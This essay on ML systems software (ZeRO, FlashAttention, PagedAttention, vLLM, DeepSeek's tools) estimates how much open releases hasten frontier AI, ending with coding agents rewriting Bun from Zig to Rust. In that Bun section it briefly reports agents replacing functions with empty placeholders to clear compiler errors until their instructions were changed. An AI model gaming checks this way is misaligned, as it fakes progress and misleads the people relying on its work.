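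where C is the number of operations the training run needs, F is a processor's peak speed in operations per second, p is the price of renting it for a second, and u is utilisation, the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. The number of processors drops out because twice as many finish in half the time. Better model designs reduce C and better chips raise F, while u depends mostly on software. It is usually well below 1, since processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

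### ZeRO and the 16 bytes behind each parameter

A model's parameters take up only a small part of the memory needed to train it. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters occupy 3 GB as 16-bit numbers, yet in 2019 the standard frameworks could not train the model on a single processor with 32 GB of memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the rest of the memory used.

Most of the memory went to Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight updates. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of past gradients (the momentum) and of their squares (the variance). In mixed-precision training, the processor does most of the arithmetic with fast 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. But an update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the program also keeps a 4-byte copy of the weight. Each parameter then needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its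 gradient, and 4 each for the copy, the momentum and the variance, which makes 16 bytes. For GPT-2 that comes to 24 GB, before counting anything else in memory.

Ordinary data parallelism puts all 16 bytes on every processor, so a run on 64 processors stores 64 identical sets of Adam's records. ZeRO, which Microsoft released in its DeepSpeed library, makes each of N processors responsible for 1/N of the parameters. Users can choose how much to split: only the optimizer states (the 12 bytes of Adam's records), the gradients as well, or everything. For a model with Ψ parameters, the choice has these effects:

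| What the processors split | Bytes on each processor | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 processors | Numbers each processor sends per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16Ψ | 120 GB | 2Ψ |
| Optimizer states | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 31.4 GB | 2Ψ |
| Optimizer states and gradients | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 16.6 GB | 2Ψ |
| Optimizer states, gradients and weights | 16Ψ/N | 1.9 GB | 3Ψ |

Much of this memory saving requires no extra communication between processors. In ordinary data parallelism, the processors add up their gradients, which moves about Ψ numbers, and then distribute the totals, which moves another Ψ. ZeRO gives each processor only the gradient totals for its own share of the weights. The processor updates those weights and sends the new values to the others, so the traffic is still 2Ψ. Splitting the storage of the weights as well raises the traffic by half, because every processor has to fetch each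 layer's weights just before using them, once on the way forward through the model and again on the way back.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a training program saves for computing gradients. For GPT-2, with 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, they take another 60 GB. The program can cut this to about 8 GB by discarding most of them and recomputing them later, which adds about a third more computation. ZeRO also has smaller tools for this part of memory, including one that gathers free memory into continuous blocks. In extreme cases, runs had run out of space with over 30% of the memory still free because it was too scattered to use.

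Rajbhandari and colleagues measured ZeRO's speed on NVIDIA's V100 processors, so their figures are now historical. Their software at the time could split everything except the weights. On 400 V100s it ran models of 100 billion parameters at more than 38 trillion operations per second per processor, over ten times as fast as the best existing system, Megatron-LM. The comparison somewhat favors ZeRO, because Megatron-LM worked well within a single machine but had to split models of that size between machines joined by slow connections. In one such test, with 40 billion parameters, it reached less than 5% of the hardware's peak.

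Convenience probably mattered more than speed to most users. Ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters, whereas ZeRO could handle 13 billion without requiring users to rewrite the model. The idea has since spread beyond DeepSpeed. PyTorch includes its own version, fully sharded data parallelism, and Megatron-LM can split Adam's optimizer state in the same way.

A model that fits in memory can still be too expensive to train. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB of memory, or 16 GB on each of 1,024 processors, which even a V100 could hold. But Rajbhandari and colleagues warned that training one on about a thousand V100s could take more than a year.

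### FlashAttention and the cost of moving numbers

For attention over N tokens, the processor starts with three matrices, Q, K and V (queries, keys and values), each with N rows and d columns, and computes

S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

S holds a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and O contains the resulting weighted averages of the values. With N = 1,024 and d = 64, S and P each have 16 times as many entries as Q.

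A standard attention program writes the matrix of attention scores, S, to the processor's main memory, reads it back to compute its softmax, P, then writes P and reads that back too. On NVIDIA's A100, main memory delivers 1.5–2 TB per second. The small memories next to the arithmetic units deliver around 19 TB per second, but each holds only 192 KB. Softmax needs little arithmetic for each number it reads, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Dao, Fu and colleagues argued in *FlashAttention* (2022) that many earlier attempts to speed up attention had disappointing results because they reduced the arithmetic but ignored these memory transfers.

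FlashAttention processes the matrices in blocks, or tiles, small enough for the fast memory, and never writes S or P to main memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides every entry by a sum over its whole row, which the processor can't know until it has seen all the blocks. A running softmax gets round this. For each row, the program keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials measured relative to it, ℓ. It combines two blocks with

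m = max(m₁, m₂), ℓ = e^(m₁−m)·ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m)·ℓ₂,

and corrects the partial outputs to match:

O = [e^(m₁−m)·ℓ₁·O₁ + e^(m₂−m)·ℓ₂·O₂]/ℓ.

Suppose a row has scores of 1 and 3 in one block and 2 and 5 in the next. The first block gives m₁ = 3 and ℓ₁ = e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135, and the second gives m₂ = 5 and ℓ₂ = e⁻³ + 1 ≈ 1.050. Combining them gives ℓ ≈ 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 ≈ 1.203, the same value as processing all four scores together, so FlashAttention is exact. To compute gradients later in training, the program recalculates P block by block from the saved m and ℓ, which is faster than fetching a stored copy.

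Dao and colleagues proved that standard attention makes on the order of Nd + N² accesses to main memory, while FlashAttention makes on the order of N²d²/M, where N is the length of the text in tokens, d is the dimension of each attention head, and M is the number of values that fit in fast memory. For long texts, FlashAttention therefore makes fewer accesses by a factor of roughly M/d². If the fast memory holds 50,000 16-bit numbers (100 KB), that factor is about 12 for d = 64 and 3 for d = 128, ignoring constant factors. Both counts still grow with the square of the text's length.

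A test of GPT-2's attention on an A100 was close to this estimate. Because of the recalculation, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program (75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion). But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, nearly six times as fast.

Whole models speed up less than attention alone, since attention is only part of the work. In 2022, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with common implementations, and BERT-large, an older language model, 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry speed competition. The gain for BERT was smaller partly because its texts were shorter and partly because the record-holders had already tuned their code heavily. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives a typical speed-up of two to three times over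 standard PyTorch attention. A team that already has good private kernels should expect a smaller gain.

These figures are also historical, and the bottleneck has since moved. NVIDIA's B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100, but computes exponentials no faster, and softmax needs one exponential per score. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated the time each operation takes for a tile of 128 × 128 scores with d = 128. The matrix multiplications take 4 × 128³/8,192 = 1,024 clock cycles on each of the B200's processing units, and the exponentials take 128²/16 = 1,024. On an H100 the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could easily finish while the multiplications were still running. FlashAttention-4 overlaps the two operations more tightly, computes some exponentials on the ordinary multiply-and-add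 circuits, and skips corrections to the running softmax when they aren't needed.

FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's B200 chip, 71% of the chip's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own kernel library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton, an open kernel language. For texts of 32,768 tokens, NVIDIA reports that it is 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the forward calculation and 3.15 times as fast on the backward one. FlashAttention-2 came out in 2023, before the B200, so those figures mainly show how much speed a laboratory would lose by running old kernels on new chips.

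Later improvements have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents a kernel that outperforms FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average across 24 test settings. Language models normally use causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. With causal attention, the new kernel was 8% faster on the backward calculation but 1.5% slower on the forward one. Others are extending the code to lower-precision number formats. *FLAMIA* (2026), from Yandex, adds several optimisations to a published 4-bit version of FlashAttention-4.

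How much a faster attention kernel cuts the cost of training depends on attention's share of the running time, a, and on how many times as fast attention becomes, s. The whole run becomes 1/(1 − a + a/s) times as fast. If attention takes 30% of the time, a kernel that is 5.7 times as fast speeds up training by 33%, one that is 1.3 times as fast by 7%, and one that is 7.3% faster by only 2%. Attention takes a larger share of the time on long texts, so the same kernels save more for developers of long-context models.

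### PagedAttention and wasted memory

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. The weights of a model with 13 billion parameters take up 26 GB, which an A100 can read in about 17 milliseconds. It can therefore generate at most about 60 tokens per second for a single user, with its arithmetic units nearly idle. If it serves 20 users together, it produces 20 tokens each time it reads the weights. The cost of a token therefore depends heavily on how many requests fit into memory at the same time.

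For each request, the engine stores the keys and values of all tokens so far in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the cache size for OPT-13B, a smaller version of Meta's OPT-175B, as about 800 KB per token. This is the product of 2 (a key and a value), 5,120 (the model's width), 40 (its layers) and 2 (bytes per number). A request of 2,048 tokens therefore needs 1.6 GB. On a 40 GB A100, the weights leave about 12 GB for caches, enough for only seven requests of that length.

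Earlier engines wasted most of this space. They stored each cache in one continuous stretch of memory and reserved enough for the longest possible answer, since nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. A request that stopped at 600 tokens still occupied room for 2,048. Stretches of different sizes also left gaps too small for the next request. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4–38.2% of the cache memory in existing systems held actual tokens.

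Their solution, PagedAttention, copies an old method from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and the engine assigns a new one only when the last is full. With 16 tokens per block, the 600-token request takes 38 blocks, or 608 places, so it wastes 8 places instead of 1,448. Requests can also share blocks. If a user wants several answers to the same prompt, the engine stores the prompt once. Sharing saved up to 55% of the memory with beam search, a method that develops several candidate answers side by side.

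Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this technique and measured two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems, FasterTransformer and Orca, with the same delay for users. At a fixed rental price, that cuts the cost of a token to between a half and a quarter of what it was. But those were the engines of 2023. Paging is now standard, so choosing vLLM over another modern engine does not bring a fourfold gain.

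### How fast open engines are now

Recent inference benchmarks measure tokens per processor and speed for each user. Larger batches produce more tokens per processor, which lowers the cost, but make each user wait longer. In December 2025, the vLLM team reported 2,200 tokens per second per NVIDIA H200 when serving DeepSeek's model across many processors (vLLM, 2025). In a 2026 post focused on speed for each user, the team reported 230 tokens per second on DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most companies offering that model achieved. The team also reported in that post that a vLLM deployment ranked first among 12 providers of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B.

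The team presents these results as evidence that the fastest service doesn't require private software. That seems fair for open-weight models, since an outside company, Artificial Analysis, ran the comparison, and the optimisations are in vLLM's public code or on their way there. But the deployment used NVIDIA's newest processors and a good deal of tuning for individual models, while many of the other providers may have cared more about cost than speed. The comparison also can't include the engines that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their own models, because nobody else can run those models.

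Open-source serving engines now support new models almost immediately. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang engine, had software ready to serve and further train DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), the rival engine vLLM supports more than 1,000 model designs, and its developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026. A small company no longer has to write much serving code to offer a new model.

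### What DeepSeek published in February 2025

DeepSeek was already running a large service on the code it released, whereas most efficient code from universities has to be proven in use elsewhere. On 21 February 2025, the company promised to publish five code repositories in a week (TechNode, 2025), and it released the first, FlashMLA, three days later.

Most of the tools address problems of mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1. In these models, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts sit on different processors, so tokens constantly have to travel between them. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) describes the main releases and gives the company's own measurements:

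| Tool | What it does | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Runs attention during text generation, for models that compress the KV cache | 580 trillion operations per second on an H800 |
| DeepEP | Carries tokens to the processors that hold their experts, and carries the results back | None given |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers | Over 1,350 trillion operations per second, from about 300 lines of core code |
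| DualPipe | Schedules training so that communication and calculation overlap | None given |
| EPLB | Spreads the work of busy experts across processors | None given |
| 3FS | Stores and delivers training data, saved models and caches | 6.6 TiB read per second across 180 machines |

Other developers picked up the tools quickly. Eight days after FlashMLA appeared, Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, published a kernel that was 20–35% faster in realistic conditions. NVIDIA developed its own communication software on a branch of DeepEP and integrated it into Megatron's core library. *MT DeepEP* adapts the code to processors from the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads. Both vLLM and SGLang can use DeepEP and DeepGEMM. FlashMLA itself drew on earlier public work. It stores the KV cache in pages, as PagedAttention does, with 64 tokens per page.

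DeepSeek did not release the complete inference engine that joins these parts. In April 2025 it explained that the engine had started as a copy of vLLM more than a year earlier and had since changed too much to be useful to others. The engine also depended on DeepSeek's internal tools for managing its machines, and the company had too few people to maintain a public version. It decided to contribute separate features to existing projects instead. It did not announce a release of its training framework either.

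DeepSeek's practical reasons for withholding its engine are believable, because it had just published several of the hardest parts to write. Withholding the engine doesn't seem to have kept others far behind. DeepSeek reported that each machine in its service produced about 14,800 tokens per second, or roughly 1,850 for each of its eight H800 processors. Ten months later, vLLM reached 2,200 tokens per second on each H200. The comparison is loose, because the H200 has more memory and faster access to it and the workloads differed, but it suggests that outsiders with the published parts could rebuild something similar to the engine in less than a year.

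### What frontier laboratories take from public code

DeepSeek's training framework runs on PyTorch, and the company credits PyTorch and vLLM with speeding up its work. Companies that keep the weights of their best models private disclose less about their software, but scattered documents from 2025 show that they also rely on public code.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, in PyTorch with Triton kernels and used the FlashAttention algorithms to save memory and time, according to its model card. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists JAX, which is public, and Pathways, Google's in-house system for coordinating large numbers of processors. In September 2025, Anthropic traced part of a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to a bug in XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, on Google's chips.

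The evidence for inference engines is weaker. PyTorch (2025) lists xAI among the institutions that support SGLang, and the vLLM team names Meta and Mistral among the companies using its engine in production. Support may mean donated processors or a few engineers' time, and a company can use an open engine for research or a minor product while serving its main model with private code. None of these documents shows which software serves GPT, Claude or Gemini to the public.

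Public code appears to be most common at the bottom of the software stack. A private framework would be expensive to maintain, unfamiliar to new employees, and of little advantage to a laboratory. Laboratories have more reason to write their own programs for coordinating a huge training run or serving a particular model, because those programs depend much more on each laboratory's designs and machines. Kernels fall somewhere in between. A Meta engineer helped write FlashAttention-4, and two others at the company then worked on the faster version by Stashuk and colleagues.

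How much a laboratory gains from a released kernel depends on what it would otherwise have used. Suppose a kernel reduces training costs by 5%. A company spending $1 billion on training saves $50 million, which would pay for a large team to write the kernel privately, so the company probably has such a team already. A university group spending $200,000 saves $10,000, which could never have justified hiring an engineer to write it. The university therefore depends far more on the release, despite its smaller savings.

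This argument is weaker for new ideas than for good implementations of familiar ones. FlashAttention came from Stanford and the University at Buffalo, PagedAttention came largely from Berkeley, and no public evidence shows that a frontier laboratory had either technique first. A laboratory that can pay for a kernel team may still not think of using a running softmax for attention. Once the idea is public, though, such a laboratory can write its own version from the paper, so the paper may be worth nearly as much to it as the software. OpenAI's model card credits the FlashAttention algorithms but doesn't make clear whose code the company ran.

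### How much of algorithmic progress is systems software

Researchers who study AI progress often track effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which software and algorithms use it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast that efficiency improves. Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

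Almost none of this measured progress comes directly from systems software, because the estimate counts operations (C in the cost formula), not hours or dollars. FlashAttention made GPT-2's attention nearly six times as fast but slightly increased the number of operations, so it contributes nothing on this measure. ZeRO doesn't reduce C either, and PagedAttention affects only the running of finished models. The gain of 2.8 times a year came mostly from better architectures, training recipes and data, so open-source libraries can't be credited with all of it.

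Systems software affects utilisation, u, which has risen much more slowly than algorithmic efficiency. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM put utilisation at about 21% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 46% for PaLM, a gain of 2.2 times in two years. At Ho and colleagues' rate, algorithms would have improved eightfold over the same period. In 2024, Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model, so the rise did not continue. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a laboratory at 40% could run at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, even with perfect software.

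But utilisation can stay flat even when developers do a lot of useful work on software. Each new generation of chips shifts the bottleneck, as the B200 did with exponentials, and old kernels then waste much of the new hardware. Part of FlashAttention-4's advantage over FlashAttention-2 appears in the statistics as better hardware. Number formats cause the same problem. DeepGEMM lets developers use chips' higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which appears in the formula as a larger F, even though the chips would not reach that speed without the software.

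For running models, the contributions are even harder to separate. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. Smaller models of equal ability, cheaper chips and lower profit margins all contribute to that fall. PagedAttention's two- to fourfold improvement is large for a single piece of software, but it was a one-time gain, so it can explain only a small part of such a steep decline.

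Systems software may contribute more by making other advances usable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the algorithmic gains of 2012–2023, which they estimated at about 22,000 times in total, by removing individual innovations from small models. Those experiments explained less than a factor of 10. Most of the gain the researchers could account for came from the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with computation. Developers get that advantage only by training at large scale, which requires software like Megatron-LM and ZeRO. The researchers attribute the whole gain to the transformer, and no one has yet measured how much of it depended on the code for training one across thousands of processors.

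## How much sooner a release brings frontier AI

A library can save thousands of engineers time and still do little to hasten the most capable systems. The relevant quantity is the counterfactual speed-up, or how much earlier those systems arrive than they would have without the release. Nobody appears to have measured this for any machine-learning software, but a rough formula can at least show what it depends on and whether a plausible answer is closer to a day or a year.

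### A formula for the direct gain

The formula is an illustration rather than a published result, and the inputs in the examples are invented. Let s be the share of frontier progress made by the software's users, and g the proportion by which the software speeds up their research. Let L be the replacement time: how long it would take for equivalent software to become available if this release had not happened. Then

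direct gain ≈ s × g × L.

Suppose a post-training library makes its users' research 5% faster, and nobody else would have published a similar one for a year. In those 12 months, the users do research that would otherwise have taken 12.6 months, which puts them 0.6 months ahead. If they account for 30% of progress at the frontier, the frontier moves forward by 0.3 × 0.05 × 12 = 0.18 months, or about five days. In a much larger case, everyone at the frontier uses the software, it makes them all 10% faster, and a substitute would have taken two years. The gain is then 1 × 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 months. But if the AI system in question is only three months away, the calculation can include no more than three months of the time before a substitute would have appeared.

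The inputs are correlated because the laboratories that make most of the progress at the frontier can also replace missing software fastest, so it is safer to calculate the gain for each group of users and add the results. Suppose the frontier laboratories make 80% of the progress and would need two months to write the library themselves, while everyone else makes 20% and would wait two years. With g at 5% for both groups, the gain is 0.8 × 0.05 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 24 = 0.32 months, or about ten days. Using two years for everyone would give 1.2 months, nearly four times as much. Outsiders can easily make this mistake because they can only see when the public substitute appears.

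The gains from single releases also don't add up to the effect of open-source software as a whole. vLLM and SGLang do much the same job, so if either disappeared, most of its users could switch to the other fairly quickly. L is therefore small for each, and so is the gain. But if nothing like them had ever existed, every company serving an open-weight model would have had to write its own engine.

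### Why research speeds up less than the tool suggests

A tool that makes one job twice as fast doesn't make a researcher twice as fast. If it touches a fraction f of the work and makes that part k times as fast, the whole becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and it also gives the effect of a faster attention kernel on a whole training run. Suppose debugging takes up a fifth of a team's time and a new library halves it. Then f = 0.2 and k = 2, and the team works 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast, so g is 0.11. A library that removed debugging altogether would only raise that to 1.25. Even the 10% in the large case above requires a tool that doubles the speed of nearly a fifth of everything its users do.

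The law can apply more than once. Suppose a faster attention kernel speeds up training by 7%. If waiting for training runs makes up half of a research project's time, the project speeds up by only about 3.5%. Researchers also do other work during runs, so the true figure is probably lower.

However, Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When experiments become easier to run, researchers run more of them and may try designs that nobody would have bothered with before. Langenkamp and Yue also make the bolder claim that tools change which ideas occur to people. If so, g would be larger than the formula suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

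*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the same law to criticise a forecast centred on a software-driven intelligence explosion. The forecasters estimated how long each milestone would take without help from AI, then how much AI would accelerate the work. The critique's point also applies to ordinary libraries, because once a tool has made one part of research almost instantaneous, the time research takes depends on the parts the tool doesn't speed up.

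Computing power may be one of those parts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is roughly the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a human would need. The time horizon and computing power each grew at a constant rate between 2019 and 2025. In the paper's model, spending on computing also produces better algorithms, so the time horizon must grow in proportion to computing power. If that is right, software that only saves engineers' time does little to speed up frontier AI, and its g is close to zero.

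There are reasons to doubt this strong conclusion. The model rules out a runaway process in which AI keeps improving its own software without extra chips, so anyone who expects such a process will reject the model. Whitfill and colleagues also describe their experimental evidence as limited. Any two quantities that each grow at a steady rate will look proportional, whatever the cause, so the record since 2019 can't settle the question. It seems fair to conclude that g is lower for labour-saving tools than a survey of engineers who use them would suggest, but not that it is zero.

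### Gains from more efficient code

Code that gets more out of each processor needs a different calculation, because it acts like a purchase of extra chips. Suppose a release multiplies a laboratory's effective compute by m, and effective compute grows r-fold each year anyway. The laboratory would have reached the same level t years later, where rᵗ = m, so the release is worth

t = ln m / ln r years.

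If a release raises a laboratory's effective compute by 15% (m = 1.15), and that compute already grows fifteenfold a year (r = 15), the gain is ln(1.15)/ln(15) = 0.140/2.708 = 0.052 years, or about 19 days. The laboratory would have gained the same 15% in those 19 days without the release.

An r of 15 is what one gets by combining Ho and colleagues' estimate for algorithms, 2.8 times a year, with computing power that grows about 5.4 times a year. The second figure is an assumption. If r is lower, each improvement is worth more time, because the laboratory would have taken longer to make up the difference by other means. The effect of a faster attention kernel in a training run that spends 30% of its time on attention would be roughly this:

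| Speed of the new attention kernel | Speed of the whole training run | Days gained if r = 15 | Days gained if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 times the old one | 1.02 times | 3 | 4 |
| 1.3 times | 1.07 times | 9 | 15 |
| 1.8 times | 1.15 times | 19 | 32 |
| 5.7 times | 1.33 times | 38 | 65 |

The last row is for the original FlashAttention measured against a standard attention program, so it would apply only to a laboratory with nothing better than the standard program. A laboratory with a private kernel 5% slower than the public one would gain about two days at r = 15.

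Counting an entire efficiency gain both as extra computing power and as faster research would be double counting. A laboratory can use each hour of processor time it saves on a larger model or on more experiments, but not both.

### What remains after a substitute arrives

If someone releases a kernel today, and an equivalent would otherwise have appeared a year from now, laboratories have more effective compute during that year than they would have had without the release. After that year, they would have had the same increase anyway, so the direct advantage disappears. A 19-day lead in effective compute would therefore last only until the equivalent would have appeared.

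Some of the benefit from research done before the substitute comes out remains afterward. If the extra computing power or a more convenient library helped people find a better training method six days early, they still have that method. s × g × L measures this remaining benefit, which grows until the substitute arrives and then stops growing because researchers in both worlds have equally good software.

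If the pace of research depends only on how far research has already got, this lead will still be five days in ten years. Better AI helps researchers build still better AI, so the gap in ability between the two worlds may widen as progress accelerates, but the second world will still reach every milestone five days after the first.

The lead can also shrink, because chip factories, data centres and power lines take years to build, and their completion dates depend little on the software. If new data centres later make the whole field twice as fast, the field needs only half as long to redo the research behind a five-day lead, so the lead shrinks to two and a half days.

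The lead grows only if a release brings in something, such as people or money, that the substitute would not have brought in later. Extra investment makes a larger difference over time only if it grows faster than the rest of the field, perhaps by persuading other investors to join. An extra $2 billion growing at 20% a year becomes more than $12 billion after ten years, but if all other investment in AI also grows at 20%, the extra money remains the same share of the total. TensorFlow could plausibly have increased its lead by bringing in people, because Rock's evidence suggests that it drew them into deep learning, though many would probably have arrived through Torch or PyTorch a year or two later.

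### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers have measured the headline speed-up k more often than the other quantities. Developers publish it when they release a tool, usually for tasks on which the tool does well. For kernels, researchers have also measured something close to m, but only against other public kernels and the chip maker's own library, not against a frontier laboratory's private code. The annual growth r is partly estimated and partly assumed, and Ho and colleagues' range for algorithms alone is wide.

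The values of s, g and f are guesses. Frontier developers use public tools but don't disclose how much of their progress comes from the teams that use each tool. Estimating f would require records of how researchers spend their time. Yue and colleagues' contest came closest to an experiment on g, but it measured the quality of a prediction after 48 hours rather than the speed of research over months.

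A little evidence about L comes from cases in which developers withheld something and others reproduced it. Researchers outside OpenAI needed about two years to get the weights of a model like GPT-3, and outsiders took some months to reproduce AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, while its code was unavailable. Both were whole models, which require data and a great deal of computing, so a library on its own should usually take less time to reproduce.

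Multiplying guesses gives a very uncertain result. If s, g and L in the small case could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7, in either direction. The five days could then be anything from less than one day to more than a month. The estimate is still useful, because it would take several extreme errors in the same direction for an ordinary library to bring frontier AI forward by a year.

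### Whether small projects matter

Most projects would bring frontier AI forward by far less than five days. Some people who worry about AI argue that even tiny gains matter, because they affect everyone alive. According to one forum calculation, a machine-learning engineer's project to automate part of coding, assumed to take 400 hours, would bring advanced AI forward enough to shorten the lives of existing people by about 17 years in total. That is about 370 hours of life lost for each hour of work, or about 0.07 seconds for each of eight billion people.

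The calculation assumed that faster progress in AI raises the risk of human extinction. Anyone who accepts that should worry much more about widely used software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI kills everyone soon after it arrives (another invented figure). If it arrived five days earlier, as in the small case, the expected loss would be about 12 million years of life, even if the probability stayed the same. A release therefore can't be ignored just because it speeds up AI by only five days. The disagreement is over whether a typical project speeds it up at all.

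One reply was that only work at the frontier counts, and that most of it happens inside a few laboratories. A typical capabilities project might even slow progress by occupying capable people with work that doesn't advance the best systems. On this view, s in the formula is close to zero. The person who made this objection acknowledged that such projects could still bring more people into AI, some of whom would end up working near the frontier. This route is slow and indirect, and it seems to apply more to something like PyTorch than to one engineer's side project.

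The objection also undermines the use of an average. The calculation started from the effect of a typical project, and its author agreed that this reveals little about a particular one. If one project in a thousand brought frontier AI forward by a day and the other 999 had no effect, the average would be about 86 seconds, which is wrong for every project. A more informative test is whether researchers at the leading laboratories would use the software and whether it would speed up a large part of their work. A coding tool might well pass that test, while a slightly better image classifier for farmers would not.

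A project's effect on the frontier also depends on what the engineer would have done instead. If she works on a side project when she could have taken a job at a frontier laboratory, the project may slow the frontier, because the laboratory loses her labour. Nothing offsets the project's contribution if she would otherwise have been on holiday. A release can also redirect its users' time. An open framework can draw researchers into a line of work with little future when they might have spent the time on something more promising, although nobody can be confident in advance about which work is promising.

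Other critics thought the argument applied too broadly. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, since Carver Mead realised that people didn't need to cut the film for each transistor by hand. If 400 hours of coding automation is harmful, so is nearly every improvement in computing. This objection is a weak refutation, since all those improvements may have hastened AI a little, but it does show that the argument gives an engineer no reason to single out this project. Critics also complained that the calculation counted only harms, so its total could only be negative.

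The author later found a more important flaw. If nobody can do much to change whether advanced AI turns out to be safe, bringing it forward may be good overall, because living people would enjoy the benefits of a good outcome for longer. So even with a perfect estimate of the speed-up, a developer deciding whether to release the software would also need to know whether people would use the extra time gained by withholding it to make AI safer.

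### Coding agents and the rewriting of Bun

Until recently, L for a large piece of software depended mainly on how long a team of skilled programmers would need to write it. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and respond to the results, have started to change that. The best-documented example comes from outside machine learning. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The agents rewrote all 535,496 lines of Zig code in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

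Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's model, how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Other agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through the rest of the 1,448-file codebase. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others searched for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another corrected them.

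According to *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, this translation took about two days. None of the new code worked at first. Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors, and when agents began replacing functions with empty placeholders to clear the errors, he had to change their instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's tests until every one passed on all six platforms Bun supports. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

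Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also used an early version of an Anthropic model that outsiders couldn't yet buy. The year of human work is his own guess. He reports that the port introduced 19 faults, all since fixed. Willison (2026), an outside programmer, confirmed that the new code is in use by searching the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This shows that Anthropic trusts the port, but the port could still have serious bugs.

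If his guess is right, the rewriting took about a thirty-third of the time. The full replacement took longer, 45 days from the start of the work to the release on 17 June of the first version of Claude Code to use the port. The comparison with a year may understate the change, because Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite that brought users no new features, so the realistic alternative was not to do it at all. Agents can shorten L for software that people were already planning to replace, and can also produce substitutes that nobody would have thought worth the labour.

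### Rebuilding code that nobody can see

Bun is a favourable case because the agents had the original working code to translate line by line, and more than a million automatic checks written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust. Replacement time concerns a situation where the code was never released, so whoever builds the substitute must devise the program's structure as well as its details, often without a test suite.

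*MirrorCode* comes closer to this situation. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, a research group that tests AI agents. The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with documentation and some example tests. It must write a new program whose output matches the original's exactly, including on hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for analysing evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would have needed two to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001.

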